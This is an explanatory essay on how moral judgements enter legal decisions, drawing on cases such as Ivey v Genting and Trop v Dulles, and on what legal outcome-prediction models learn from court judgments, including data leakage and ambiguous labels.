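# Moral judgement in language models for legal decisions, and the role of domain experts in shaping it

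## How do moral judgements enter legal decisions and the models built on them?

Legal natural language processing (legal NLP) uses computer programs to sort legal documents, search for relevant cases, help with drafting and predict how a court will decide. Most of these programs now use language models, which learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text. Courts have to settle matters of record, such as the date on a contract, but also questions that need a moral evaluation, such as whether a driver took reasonable care, a company director acted dishonestly or a punishment is cruel. A model that predicts or drafts decisions has to produce answers to these moral questions too, and legal experts disagree about them. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that argues against automating judges, treats this as one of the main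 obstacles to automation.

### Lawyers, judges and the trial

A person with a legal problem usually goes first to a lawyer. The lawyer turns the result the client wants (such as not paying for someone's injury) into a claim, which is an argument that the law supports that result. The two sides' lawyers normally exchange their claims in writing before any trial, and most disputes settle at that point.

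A lawyer's central duty is to the client. According to Valvoda and colleagues, lawyers' only duties to the public are to commit no crimes and to meet their professional obligations. This is true even of public defenders, who are paid by the state. Judges have no clients. They work for the state, and their duty to the public is to decide cases correctly and fairly.

A trial generally has two stages. In the fact-finding stage, each side presents its version of what happened, using documents, witnesses and physical evidence, and the judge decides which version is correct. (Sometimes a jury decides instead. English juries sit in many criminal cases but few civil ones, and American courts use juries more widely.) In the second stage, the lawyers argue about what the law is and how it fits those facts, and the judge then applies it. The judge can decide only the violations that a party has alleged,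 and must explain the result. If the losing side appeals, the higher court typically reconsiders the legal argument but accepts the facts as the trial court found them.

Moral judgements enter legal decisions both when courts find facts and when they apply the law. A judge who finds that a witness is honest, or that a defendant was reckless or malicious, is making a moral judgement as well as recording events. When courts apply the law, they often have to decide what would be reasonable, fair, just or cruel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*, they do so because a statute or earlier case law requires it, or because there is no other intelligible way to decide.

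### Precedent, and how judges make law

England, the United States, Australia and India have common law systems, in which some court decisions, called precedents, become law for later courts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a common law precedent partly constitutes the law: roughly, the law is what the court stated because the court stated it. This gives it more force than a past decision that is merely good evidence of what the law is because competent people reached it with care. Later courts must therefore follow even a mistaken precedent until a court with the power to overrule it does so. Lower courts cannot overrule the courts above them. Most cases create no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and dispute only what happened.

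What a precedent requires is often unclear. In the entry's example, a person falls ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court holds the manufacturer liable to her even though they have no contract. The ruling might cover beverages, anything people consume, or any article for human use. A later judge with a case about a harmful hair dye would need to know which. Judges rarely state their rulings in a fixed form of words, so the later judge has to work out the ruling from the reasoning.

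Judges can also "distinguish" a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the facts differ. Suppose a court has ruled that a person who received trust property as a gift, in breach of the trust, must give it back. In a later case, the recipient relied on the gift when she took on another commitment, and giving it back would now hurt her. The later court may rule that such a recipient keeps the property. It can narrow the earlier rule in this way as long as its own ruling retains all the earlier conditions and still supports the earlier result. It is hard to see how a judge could decide that reliance should change the result without some view of what is fair between the parties.

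Common law judges make law as well as apply it, and Valvoda and colleagues consider reinterpreting old precedents in light of present social needs an important part of the job. In civil law systems, such as those of France, Germany, Japan and China, courts rely mainly on statutes, and past decisions carry some weight but are not binding.

Precedent also changes what moral words mean in court. If a court holds that money is not a "just remedy" in some type of case, that holding becomes part of the legal meaning of "just". After enough such decisions, the legal meaning can differ greatly from the ordinary one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that legal "murder" may require no intention to kill, and that an "equitable" remedy may be manifestly unfair. It also cites the Supreme Court of Canada, which treats a publication as criminally obscene only if it is "harmful", but uses that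 word to mean what the community regards as degrading or intolerable. The test therefore concerns prevailing attitudes rather than harm in the philosopher's sense. A model that learns from judgments learns this vocabulary with nothing to mark which uses of "harmful" or "fault" are moral evaluations and which have become technical terms.

### The rule of law and substantive justice

Lawyers assess a legal system in two quite different ways, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. The rule of law concerns the form of law and the manner of its application. Valvoda and colleagues pick out four principles:

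- Consistency: courts treat like cases alike and keep judges' biases out of the result. The principle is not absolute, since the law sometimes has to develop.
- Access to justice: people can get legal advice and a hearing without prohibitive cost, delay or travel.
- Equality before the law: politicians and judges live under the rules they make.
- Comprehensibility: the law is public, understandable and free of contradiction, and courts give satisfactory explanations of their decisions.

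Other lists use different categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016, revised June 2026) uses "access" to cover being able both to find out what the law requires and to use the courts. Some theorists would also add substantive ideals such as human rights or respect for private property, but that is much more controversial.

Substantive justice concerns whether the content of a law or decision is morally good. A system of racial segregation could be clear, consistent, public and impartially administered, and still be morally indefensible. Likewise, a program that decides similar cases the same way scores well on consistency even if its decisions are morally bad.

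Valvoda and colleagues give three links between law and morality. First, law deals with inherently moral issues, such as abortion and homicide. Second, legislators often make laws in pursuit of moral ends, such as reducing crime, furthering racial and gender equality or redistributing wealth. Third, the state uses law to coordinate itself, which makes both good and evil possible on a larger scale. They cite the encyclopedia's entry on legal positivism for these links, but the current version of that entry gives a different second link, which is that law can always be judged as just or unjust, whereas a fugue, for instance, cannot. The difference matters a little because the entry's link applies to every law, including the many that have no obvious moral purpose.

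None of this depends on the old dispute over whether an unjust law is still law. Even legal positivists, who hold that the existence of law depends on social facts and not on its merits, accept that judges do a great deal of moral reasoning.

### Rules and moral standards

Some legal questions don't call for such reasoning. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, defines a rule as a norm that attaches a determinate result to one or more triggering facts. His example is a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which leaves a court almost nothing to judge once it knows the driver's speed.

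A moral standard is a norm that a court can apply only by making a value judgement. Examples include the ban on "cruel and unusual" punishment in the United States Constitution and the duty to drive with reasonable care. Two judges might agree on the speed, the rain and the distance to the car in front, and still disagree about whether the driver was careful enough.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis, distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a standard gets its content afterwards, when someone applies it to what they did. Rules therefore tend to cost more to create, and standards cost more to interpret and apply, which helps explain the appeal of automating the human work of applying standards. But a program that applies a standard such as "reasonable care" supplies part of the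 content itself, whereas a program that applies a speed limit carries out a choice that a legislature has already made.

The boundary between the two is not sharp. Precedents can settle so many details of a standard that applying it in common situations becomes nearly mechanical, leaving the hard evaluations for unusual cases.

### Two ways to get a decision from a model

Early legal AI depended on people to write the law into the program. Hypo, a system from the late 1980s, reasoned from one case to another by their similarities and differences, often using features that people had extracted by hand. These systems were laborious to update, because a new court decision can change the law. Most current systems learn from data instead.

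In supervised learning, researchers collect past examples and give each one a label, which is the answer the model should give. In outcome prediction, where the model predicts a court's decision, the example is usually a description of the facts and the label is what the court decided. Valvoda and colleagues show a case from a dataset of European Court of Human Rights judgments. It concerns a girl born in 1981 with Down syndrome and a damaged heart and lungs, and the recorded outcome is "Articles: 2, 6" (the right to life and the right to a fair trial). Researchers turn this outcome into a row of ones and zeros, with one place for each law under consideration. If the only candidates were Articles 2, 3, 6 and 8, the label would be (1, 0, 1, 0).

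The model reads the facts and gives each article *k* a probability *p*ₖ of violation. The training program compares these with the label *y*ₖ, commonly by computing

L = −Σₖ [*y*ₖ log *p*ₖ + (1 − *y*ₖ) log(1 − *p*ₖ)],

and then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make L smaller. Here a probability of 0.9 for Article 2 would add about 0.1 to L, and a probability of 0.1 would add about 2.3. After many passes over thousands of cases the model gives high probabilities to the outcomes that courts actually reached. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the court decided well. If the judgment in a training case was unjust, the model gets a lower L by reproducing it.

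Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues (2023), in *The Law and NLP*, reviewed 171 papers and found that the most common objective, at about 20 per cent, was legal judgment prediction, another name for outcome prediction. (All 171 cite one earlier overview of legal NLP, so the sample may lean towards its topics.) They also observe that researchers typically present the task as modelling the "correct" application of law to facts. The court's answer is usually close to the correct one when the law sets a speed limit, but when it sets a moral standard, whether the court was correct may be the whole question, even if court records had no flaws as data.

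Developers train a general language model, the kind behind a chatbot, to predict the next word across an enormous range of text, and then train it further on examples and ratings of good responses. A user can give the model a case file with an instruction, or prompt, such as to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care and to give reasons. The prompt does not change the model's parameters, and the user does not need labelled cases. The model writes out a decision, often with fluent reasons, but these may not reflect how it reached the decision.

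The moral leanings of such a model come from several sources. Its training texts may include court judgments, along with novels, news and arguments on web forums, and its developers' view of a good response has also shaped it. Researchers often combine the two approaches by taking a model with general training and training it further on legal cases. Testing a prompted model also requires labels, because scoring it means comparing its answers with expected ones.

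### The problem

Lawyers' arguments can be assessed by a workable standard, which is whether they persuade judges and win cases. Valvoda and colleagues see no equivalent for judges' decisions. They argue that the measure of morally acceptable law is contestable because a successful judgment has to persuade litigants, politicians, academic commentators and the public, who are likely to diverge, and because the weight each group should get is also contestable. It is therefore extremely difficult to determine whether a model makes morally good decisions. Following earlier work by Talat and colleagues, they recommend, in a single sentence, including domain experts in developing the "moral sense" of NLP models. Domain experts are people with trained knowledge of the subject, here chiefly judges, lawyers, legal scholars and moral philosophers. A model's moral sense is its disposition to pick out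 the morally relevant features of a case and weigh them acceptably, which need not imply that it feels or understands anything. They do not specify which experts to include or what the experts should do when they disagree, and academic commentators, who would be obvious candidates, are among the groups likely to diverge.

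## Why is there no agreed standard for a morally acceptable decision?

When two judges agree on the facts but not on how a moral standard applies to them, their disagreement can have at least four sources:

- Meaning: they differ over what a moral word in the law covers, such as whether "cheating" has to be dishonest.
- Weight: they value competing things differently. Whether bail is "excessive" depends on how much an unconvicted person's liberty counts against the risk that she will not come back for trial.
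- Relevance: they differ over which facts matter morally. If a shop worker took money from the till, does it matter that he meant to put it back?
- Change: accepted morality moves, and they differ over whether the law has moved with it, as with "cruel and unusual" punishment.

Real cases often mix moral and legal questions. Valvoda and colleagues cite *Roe v. Wade*, in which the US Supreme Court had to consider the morality of abortion, the proper extent of federal and state power, and how to read an old constitution in a changing society. A judge could think that a woman's interest in ending a pregnancy is very strong but that state legislatures should decide how to protect it. The Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, although the constitutional text had not changed.

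### Was it cheating?

In August 2012 the professional gambler Phil Ivey won about £7.7 million over two days at Crockfords, a London casino. He was playing Punto Banco, a form of baccarat in which players bet on which of two hands will come closer to nine. The pattern on the backs of some of the casino's cards was off-centre by less than a millimetre, so a sharp-eyed player could tell which long edge of the next card was showing. This helps only if the most valuable cards (the sevens, eights and nines) all lie one way round and the rest the other way.

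Ivey's companion, Cheung Yin Sun, arranged this by asking the croupier to turn some cards one way and some the other, supposedly for luck. Ivey then asked to keep playing with the same cards, which a machine shuffled without rotating. This technique, known as edge-sorting, turns the casino's usual advantage of about 1 per cent into an advantage of about 6.5 per cent for the player when played perfectly. The casino worked out what had happened from its video recordings, returned Ivey's £1 million stake and refused to pay his winnings.

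Neither side disputed these facts, and both agreed that the betting contract contained an implied promise not to cheat. The Gambling Act 2005 makes cheating a crime but leaves open what counts as cheating. In the UK Supreme Court's unanimous judgment in *Ivey v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd t/a Crockfords*, Lord Hughes (2017) thought it would be very unwise to attempt a definition. He came closest when he described cheating as a deliberate act to gain an advantage that is objectively improper, given the nature and rules of the game, but the judge must still decide what is "improper".

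Hughes decided what counted as cheating from his view of the game. Punto Banco is a game of pure chance, with cards that neither side can know in advance. A player who secretly rearranged the cards would obviously be cheating, and Ivey got the same result through a croupier who did not realise what she was doing. But Hughes allowed that it might not be cheating to notice a difference in the backs of the cards and take advantage of it. The trial judge had also thought that faking superstition was not in itself cheating, just as it is not cheating for a skilled poker player to pretend to be foolish. Hughes therefore distinguished between exploiting a flaw in the cards and arranging the deck, a distinction that neither the statute nor the contract made.

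According to the judgment in Ivey v Genting, casinos go along with players' superstitions because they profit when players wrongly believe that a lucky charm will help. One could argue that a casino with this policy has a weaker complaint against a player who exploits it. Lord Hughes describes the policy but does not count it in Ivey's favour, and someone else might have decided that it was relevant.

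Ivey's main argument was that cheating requires dishonesty, and that he was not dishonest because the trial judge had found him genuinely convinced that he was not cheating. Hughes rejected the claim that cheating requires dishonesty. A runner who trips a rival is cheating, but people would hardly call it "dishonest". Conversely, a bridge player may legitimately play an unorthodox card to mislead an opponent. Eight of the nine judges who heard the case across three courts held that Ivey had cheated. The ninth, Lady Justice Sharp, thought that he had cheated only if he had committed the statutory offence, and that the offence required dishonesty.

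### What counts as dishonest?

The Court then reconsidered the test of dishonesty, though it did not need to. Since *R v Ghosh* in 1982, English criminal juries had asked, when dishonesty was at issue, whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary reasonable and honest people and, if so, whether the defendant must have realised that such people would see it that way.

Hughes gave six objections to the second question, chiefly that the more warped a defendant's standards are, the more it helps him. In an earlier case, a man called Gilks kept an overpayment from a bookmaker because he thought bookmakers were fair game. If a jury believed he thought this, it would have to acquit him under the second question. Civil courts had already settled on a test without that question, so the same act by the same person could be dishonest in a civil claim but not in a criminal trial.

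Under the test that Hughes adopted, the court first finds out what the defendant actually knew or believed about the facts. The belief must be genuine but need not be reasonable. The court then asks whether the conduct was honest by the standards of ordinary decent people, whatever the defendant thought of those standards. A visitor from a country with free buses who gets off a London bus without paying has done nothing dishonest if he believes the bus is free. A passenger who knows about the fare but sees nothing wrong with dodging it has no such defence.

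Under this test, a defendant's beliefs about the facts are therefore relevant, but his moral opinions are not. This is a moral choice, and English criminal courts had made a different one for 35 years. Cases from 1990 and 2020 could have different labels for identical conduct, even if public morality had not changed.

The new test also specifies whose standards the court must use, but not what they are. Hughes says that people recognise dishonesty rather than define it, and that judges must not define it for a jury. He discusses *R v Feely*, in which an employee took money from a till and said he meant to repay it. The appeal court thought such employees were usually thieves, but it imagined one who has no change for his wife's taxi, borrows from the till and replaces the money within minutes. The jury decides whether to count his intention, how quickly he repaid the money or his employer's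 ban on borrowing.

Van Domselaar (2020), in *All Judges on the Couch?*, uses the philosopher Iris Murdoch to argue that judges have to develop the ability to see which particulars matter. In Murdoch's example, a woman considers her daughter-in-law vulgar and tiresomely juvenile. She makes herself look again and comes to see the younger woman as refreshingly simple and youthful, although the younger woman's behaviour hasn't changed. Two jurors might likewise agree on every fact about the till, but one might see a small loan and the other a theft.

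Later courts affirmed the test from *Ivey v Genting Casinos*, but the legal scholars David Ormerod and Karl Laird argued that removing the subjective element would lead to uncertainty and possibly a human rights challenge.

### Do ordinary people agree?

Hughes thought juries had generally coped well with an ordinary standard of honesty. He cited cases, ranging from sophisticated banking to taking golf balls from a lake at night, rather than surveys. An earlier online survey, Honesty Lab, gives some reason for doubt. Stefan Fafinski and Emily Finch, two criminal lawyers at Brunel University, ran it with about 15,000 participants and 50 scenarios, according to *Dishonesty Means Different Things To Men and Women* (Thomas, 2009). Participants watched short clips and said whether the behaviour was dishonest and whether they would convict.

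BBC News' *Women judge, but do they convict?* reports that only 42.9 per cent of respondents thought it dishonest for a carer to pressure an elderly woman into changing her will. About twice as many thought it dishonest to wear an expensive garment once and return it to the shop as unused, according to The Irish Times' *Scientists discover what makes the difference between right and wrong*. Finch concluded that there was "no consensus on what is dishonest".

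That conclusion seems too strong, because a standard can be widely shared without being universal. According to a commentary in the Deccan Herald, about nine in ten participants agreed about a false car insurance claim, and women and men differed by only seven percentage points. The commentary also suggests that people who falsify insurance claims know they are lying and disagree only about which lies are acceptable.

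The result about the will is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Someone could think that bullying a frail woman is much worse than returning a worn dress, and still not think that "dishonest" is the word for it. Finch also said that answers seemed to depend on whether the person speaking was likeable. If so, some of the spread comes from a bias that most participants would probably disown, and not from different moral views. Participants also answered individually, whereas jurors argue with each other first. (The researchers planned to use mock juries next.)

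Still, the survey shows a gap in the legal test. If 43 per cent of people call something dishonest and 57 per cent do not, "the standards of ordinary decent people" do not settle the case until somebody decides how much agreement is enough. Counting only decent people would not help much, because choosing them already requires a view about what decency is.

### Standards that change

Albert Trop lost his US citizenship for deserting from the Army during the Second World War. In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958) the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this punishment was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Warren wrote that the ban on cruel and unusual punishment takes its meaning from "evolving standards of decency". Only three other justices joined his opinion, and Justice Brennan, who supplied the fifth vote, wrote separately.

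Warren's opinion in *Trop v. Dulles* cited, as evidence of the current standard, the near-unanimous view of "civilized nations" that statelessness is not an acceptable punishment. It also called the loss of citizenship more primitive than torture, because it destroys a person's status in organised society. Justice Frankfurter, dissenting, replied that deserters could face the death penalty, and asked whether anyone could seriously think that losing citizenship was worse than death. Here they disagreed about how severe a punishment losing citizenship is, and no finding about changing attitudes would have resolved that.

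"Evolving standards" can be read in two ways. According to Annenberg Classroom's *Court Cites ‘Evolving Standards’ When Death Penalty Imposed*, the meaning of "cruel and unusual" depends on society's attitudes to crime and punishment. On this reading, one could find the standard by studying opinion, legislation and sentencing practice. But Warren also wrote of the "progress" of a "maturing society", which implies that some changes are improvements. An earlier case, *Weems v. United States* (1910), has the same ambiguity. As quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolving Standards of Decency*, the clause may acquire meaning "as public opinion becomes enlightened by a humane justice".

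The two readings can lead to different rulings if the public becomes harsher. If most people came to support flogging, it might become constitutional on the first reading, while on the second the court would have to decide whether the public had become less enlightened. Recording a label's date is therefore enough on the first reading, but on the second the label also depends on somebody's view of moral progress.

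### What would a correct label be?

Legal philosophers disagree about whether hard cases have correct answers at all, and therefore about what a label for one would record.

H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), argued that general words have an "open texture". A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Clear cases have a correct label, but in hard cases like the toy car, existing law does not determine the result, and the judge has discretion to choose between competing interests, somewhat as a legislator would. On this view, a hard case has no correct legal label until the court decides it. The court's answer then becomes the law, and it can be criticised as a bad choice but not as a misreading. Hart did not think that judges decide such cases without regard to existing law. *Judges as moral reasoners*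 (Waldron, 2009) quotes his concession that they "do not just push away their law books".

Ronald Dworkin thought that a legal question almost always had a right answer, even if nobody could prove it and good judges disagreed about it. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he described judges as interpreters who look for the account of past law that fits the earlier decisions and shows them in their best moral light, then decide the new case by that account. On this view, the correct label for a case is the answer that follows from the best interpretation, and the court's actual decision may be wrong.

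Hughes's criticism of *Ghosh* involves judgements about both fit and morality. On fit, he objects that most earlier authority favoured a simpler rule and that there was no sign Parliament intended the change when it passed the Theft Act 1968. His main objection is moral, that the law should not excuse people for having warped standards. Waldron warns against treating fit and moral appeal as separate stages, because a judge's sense of each influences the other. On Dworkin's view, anyone correcting the labels in a dataset would have to repeat this whole exercise, and another competent lawyer could dispute the result.

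W. B. Gallie's 1956 essay *Essentially Contested Concepts* is about concepts such as art, democracy and social justice. People use these words to praise something complex, they rank its parts differently, and they know that others dispute their use. Gallie thought such disputes could continue indefinitely without anyone being confused. If "cruel" is a concept of this kind, competent users of the word would not all have to accept any single label for a hard case, and a label could record only that a punishment is cruel on a stated conception of cruelty. "Dishonest" seems a weaker candidate, given how many people agree about false insurance claims. Gallie still held that respectable arguments and evidence support the competing uses, and that a person can have good reasons for changing sides.

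Waldron asks whether judges are better at moral reasoning than legislators. He doubts it, although he does not think that judges are morally inept. He argues that their job requires an inseparable mixture of moral and legal reasoning. When a philosopher's principle conflicts with her considered judgement about a case, she can revise either one, but a judge can't drop an inconvenient precedent in the same way.

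One objection is that judges follow precedents for moral reasons, such as protecting people's expectations and treating like cases alike. Waldron is very sympathetic to this, but thinks these reasons are so complicated that the ordinary ideals of moral reasoning may be the wrong standard. Judges also decide in the name of a whole society, which includes people who reason from quite different premises.

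A hard case therefore seems to need two labels, one for what a court should decide given its texts and precedents, and another for what would be morally best if nothing bound the decision. A dataset with a single column for "the right answer" cannot record both.

Waldron also thinks that no algorithm can find the right answer to contested questions of policy, rights or political structure. Eisgruber (2012) explains in *Democracy and Disagreement* that Waldron concludes a society needs a decision-maker and has reasons to prefer a majoritarian legislature. A legislature's vote would then give a label authority without making it morally correct.

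### Does disagreement mean that no answer is better?

Disagreement that persists among careful and well-informed people after they have heard all the arguments does not by itself show that there is nothing to be right about, or that no answer is better than another. That conclusion also requires the premise that everyone would eventually accept a better answer, which is doubtful. People can disagree forever about whether a dead witness lied, even though there is a fact about whether she did. Careful philosophers also disagree about the premise itself, so anyone who relies on it should conclude that it is no better than its denial.

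A sceptic could reply that we know what sort of evidence would settle the question about the witness, even if that evidence is lost, whereas people who disagree about cruelty may have no agreed method for settling it. This is a real difference, and a reason to doubt that every hard case has a single best answer that anyone could identify. But it does not show that all answers are equally good.

Take bail again, with made-up scores out of three for protecting the accused person's liberty and for making sure that she returns to court:

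| Option | Liberty | Return to court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electronic tag | 3 | 2 |
| Bail that forces her to sell her home | 1 | 2 |
| Detention until trial | 0 | 3 |

Let *a* be the weight a judge gives to liberty and *b* the weight she gives to the return to court, both greater than zero. The tag scores 3*a* + 2*b* and detention scores 3*b*, so she prefers the tag if *b* is less than 3*a* and detention if *b* is more than 3*a*. Reasonable judges may disagree about that. But the ruinous bail scores *a* + 2*b*, which is always 2*a* less than the tag. No disagreement about the weights can make it the best option. (The scores are open to dispute too, of course, so real cases will rarely be this clean.)

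Courts and critics can also rule out some reasons without agreeing on a complete theory of morality. For example, it is a mistake to call a carer honest because she is likeable, or to condemn the bus passenger without asking what he believed about fares. Van Domselaar makes a related point about words like "cruelty", which both describe and evaluate. On Murdoch's view, a person's history affects how she applies such a word, but this does not make its meaning arbitrary, and even someone who acted well can ask how she might have acted better. The legal theorist Edlin proposes judging decisions by their intersubjective validity instead of objective truth. He considers a judge's personal response indispensable, but says she must express it through reasoning that she can communicate to different audiences.

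Those audiences may disagree about how good the reasoning is. Lady Justice Sharp's position in *Ivey* was defensible, since it rested on a definition of dishonesty that bound the criminal courts at the time. Assessing the reasons can rule out many decisions and still leave two acceptable ones, but the court had to choose whether the casino must pay Ivey.

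## What do models learn about morality from past court judgments?

Court judgments often contain a good deal of moral reasoning, but a standard outcome prediction model learns from very little of it. The model is given an account of the facts and learns which rulings tended to go with similar accounts. What it can learn about morality therefore depends on which parts of the judgment researchers include in the dataset.

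### From a judgment to a dataset

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. It publishes its judgments in an online database, HUDOC. A judgment describes the applicant, what happened and what the national courts did. It then gives the Court's assessment and its ruling on the articles in dispute.

Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022), in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, made a dataset from these judgments roughly as follows:

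1. They took the description of the facts as the model's input.
2. They took the articles that the Court found the state had violated as the successful claims.
3. They searched the judgments for all the articles that the applicant had claimed. Any article on this list that was not among the violations was a failed claim. (Earlier researchers had usually ignored claims.)
4. They dropped the articles that nobody can claim. The Convention has 51 articles, but only Articles 2 to 18 contain rights and freedoms. Fourteen remained after they also removed those missing from the test data.

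The model never gets the evidence, the parties' arguments or the Court's reasons. Two of the three language models in the study could also take in only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the researchers cut any facts beyond that limit. The label is even less detailed. Article 6 requires a fair hearing within a reasonable time, so a 1 for Article 6 could mean that a trial was rigged or that it was slow. A newer benchmark, *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), has models predict the damages that the Court awards for non-financial harm, which may recover some information about how serious a violation was.

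According to *The Judge Variable* (2025), Aletras and colleagues reported 79 per cent accuracy on 584 of this court's cases in 2016, but critics who applied similar methods to larger datasets got lower scores. In 2019, Chalkidis and colleagues used neural networks to reach up to 82 per cent on about 11,000 cases. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the problems with the data remain.

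### Facts written after the decision

Judges write up the facts after deciding the case, so Valvoda and colleagues, in their position paper on automating judges, treat the facts as part of the judge's argument. Mahari and colleagues make the same point and conclude that the facts are not neutral. Even an honest judge may select facts that support the decision. In the case of the employee who borrowed from the till to pay for his wife's taxi, a judge who thought this was honest would probably mention the taxi and how quickly he put the money back, while one who thought it was theft might mention only that his employer had banned borrowing.

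A model that is given the judge's account of the facts can predict the result partly from what the judge chose to mention. This makes the task easier than real forecasting. It also removes much of the moral work, because the model doesn't have to pick out the morally relevant facts from everything the two sides present, as a trial judge does.

Some clues are more obvious, such as wording that gives away the outcome. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes about matters such as unfair dismissal. A language model had summarised the facts of each case with instructions to leave out the outcome, but human annotators still flagged such wording in about a quarter of the test claims.

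The researchers then took a simple model that predicts outcomes from 5,000 three-word phrases. They used a language model to identify 200 phrases that seemed to give the outcome away, such as "claimant failed to", and tested what happened without them. They scored the results by F1, which combines how many of a model's positive predictions are right with how many of the real positives it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over wins, losses and other results:

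| Phrases available to the model | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 giveaways | 56.07 |
| All 5,000 in training, giveaways removed from the test | 60.85 |
| Giveaways removed before training | 61.62 |

Two human experts who read the same summaries scored about 51. A model could beat them using the giveaways alone, so beating experts on this task is weak evidence of legal skill, let alone moral skill. But the model did nearly as well without the giveaways, and Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments still contain useful information once these are removed.

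That conclusion depends on a rough list of giveaways. A law professor and a doctoral student who checked 30 phrases agreed on 73 per cent of them, and the language model agreed with the professor on only 53 per cent. One supposed giveaway, "unauthorised deduction from", may simply describe a type of claim that workers often win. Removing phrases, even with experts' help, can't restore the facts the judge left out.

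A better test would use documents from before the decision. Medvedeva and colleagues did this for the European Court of Human Rights in 2021, and their models' scores dropped. But Watson and colleagues point out that such documents may also lack information the court later relied on, so leakage might not explain the whole drop.

### What a zero means

Suppose a dataset covers Article 3 (torture and inhuman or degrading treatment), Article 6 (fair trial) and Article 8 (private and family life). A prisoner claims that the state violated Articles 3 and 6, and he wins only on Article 6. The label for his case is (0, 1, 0).

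The zero for Article 3 means that the Court considered his treatment in prison and rejected the claim, perhaps because it did not think the treatment was bad enough to be degrading. The zero for Article 8 means only that he never claimed a violation of it, so the label would be zero even if the state had invaded his private life.

Training treats the two zeros alike. If the model gives each article a probability of 0.3, each zero adds −log(1 − 0.3), or about 0.36, to the loss, and training lowers both probabilities. A model can therefore get most of its zeros right by learning what topic a case is about. For example, it can learn that a complaint about a slow trial has nothing to do with torture without learning how badly a state may treat a prisoner.

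The remedy in the 2022 study was to use three labels: + for a successful claim, − for a failed claim and ∅ for no claim. The prisoner's label becomes (−, +, ∅). One of the study's two new models, the claim–outcome model, first estimates the probability *c* that a lawyer would claim the article on these facts. It then estimates the probability *w* that the claim would win if a lawyer made it. From these it calculates

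P(+) = *cw*, P(−) = *c*(1 − *w*), P(∅) = 1 − *c*.

Suppose the probability that an applicant claims a violation of Article 3, *c*, is 0.9, and the probability that such a claim succeeds, *w*, is 0.3. The probability of a successful claim is then 0.27, of a failed claim 0.63, and of no claim 0.10. If *c* is 0.1 and *w* is still 0.3 for Article 8, the probability of a successful claim is 0.03, of a failed claim 0.07, and of no claim 0.90. The model predicts no violation of either article, but it predicts a failed claim for Article 3 and no claim for Article 8.

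The other new model, the joint model, chooses directly among the three labels. The researchers compared both with a simple baseline that predicts successful and failed claims separately. They tried each design with three underlying language models, and these are the best F1 scores in each column:

| Model | Successful claims | Failed claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple baseline | 75.06 | 10.09 |
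| Joint model | 77.15 | 21.93 |
| Claim–outcome model | 74.90 | 24.01 |

Random guessing scored 11.12 on failed claims, so the baseline was worse than chance at recognising them. The baseline's two scores come from different language models, and the one that scored 75.06 on successful claims scored 6.62 on failed ones. A shortage of failed claims in the training data doesn't seem to explain the poor performance, because the data for Article 13 contained more failed claims than successful ones and the baseline still identified none of the failed ones correctly.

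Valvoda and colleagues suspect that failed claims have no typical pattern, because judges usually reject a claim by distinguishing it from earlier successful ones. In *Wetjen and Others v. Germany*, the state put children in foster care after their religious parents caned them. The parents claimed a violation of their right to family life and lost. In *Shuruk v. Switzerland*, a mother did not want her child sent to the father, who had joined an ultra-Orthodox movement and whom she accused of domestic violence, and the Court found a violation. The cases look similar because both involve religion, abuse and state intervention, but a lawyer would see at once that in *Wetjen* the state was protecting children from their parents' violence.

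The claim–outcome model predicted *Wetjen* correctly and the best baselines did not. It is good at predicting claims and successes, and it works out the failures from those. The researchers say its advantage does not come from learning anything about the law, so the correct prediction is not evidence that it learned the moral difference. All these models are old, and a score of 24 is poor in any case, but the ambiguity of the zero would also affect a new model trained on the same labels.

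### A current model on the same court's cases

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave recent freedom-of-expression cases to GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI, and had it write an assessment as well as predict the ruling. The Court's test for these cases has four steps: whether the state interfered with expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether its aim was legitimate, and whether it was "necessary in a democratic society". The last step applies a moral standard, because the Court must weigh free expression against other interests.

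The main evaluation covered 22 cases. With only basic instructions, GPT-5.4 predicted 82 per cent of the rulings correctly, one case more than a program that always answered "violation". When the prompt included either an expert's description of the four steps or a procedure the model had worked out from the Court's official guide, it scored 77 per cent, the same as that program. The model got these results even though it also had a list of the precedents the Court had cited in its own assessment, which might have been a clue to the outcome.

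The expert's description did improve the written reasoning. Three law students compared the reasoning with the Court's assessment and rated how fully it covered each step. Their average rating rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5 when the model was given the description. But predictions were no more likely to be correct when the reasoning was fuller, so accuracy on such a dataset is a poor measure of how well a model reasons.

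The students found the biggest shortcomings at the fourth step. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, the Court accepted that outsiders could hide messages in large bundles of paper and that checking them all would overburden the staff. The model's assessments left out this practical point. Disagreeing with the ruling would not have been a moral failure, since a critic might think the Court gave the prison's convenience too much weight, but overlooking the consideration altogether is harder to defend. But the sample is very small, and about half the cases could in principle have been in the model's training data.

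### When courts change their minds

Courts have enforced moral views that later courts rejected, and a model trained on their decisions learns to reproduce those views, even if the record of those decisions is perfect. Valvoda and colleagues argue that a system trained on past legal material is likely to be backward-looking, and so cannot help the law meet society's changing needs.

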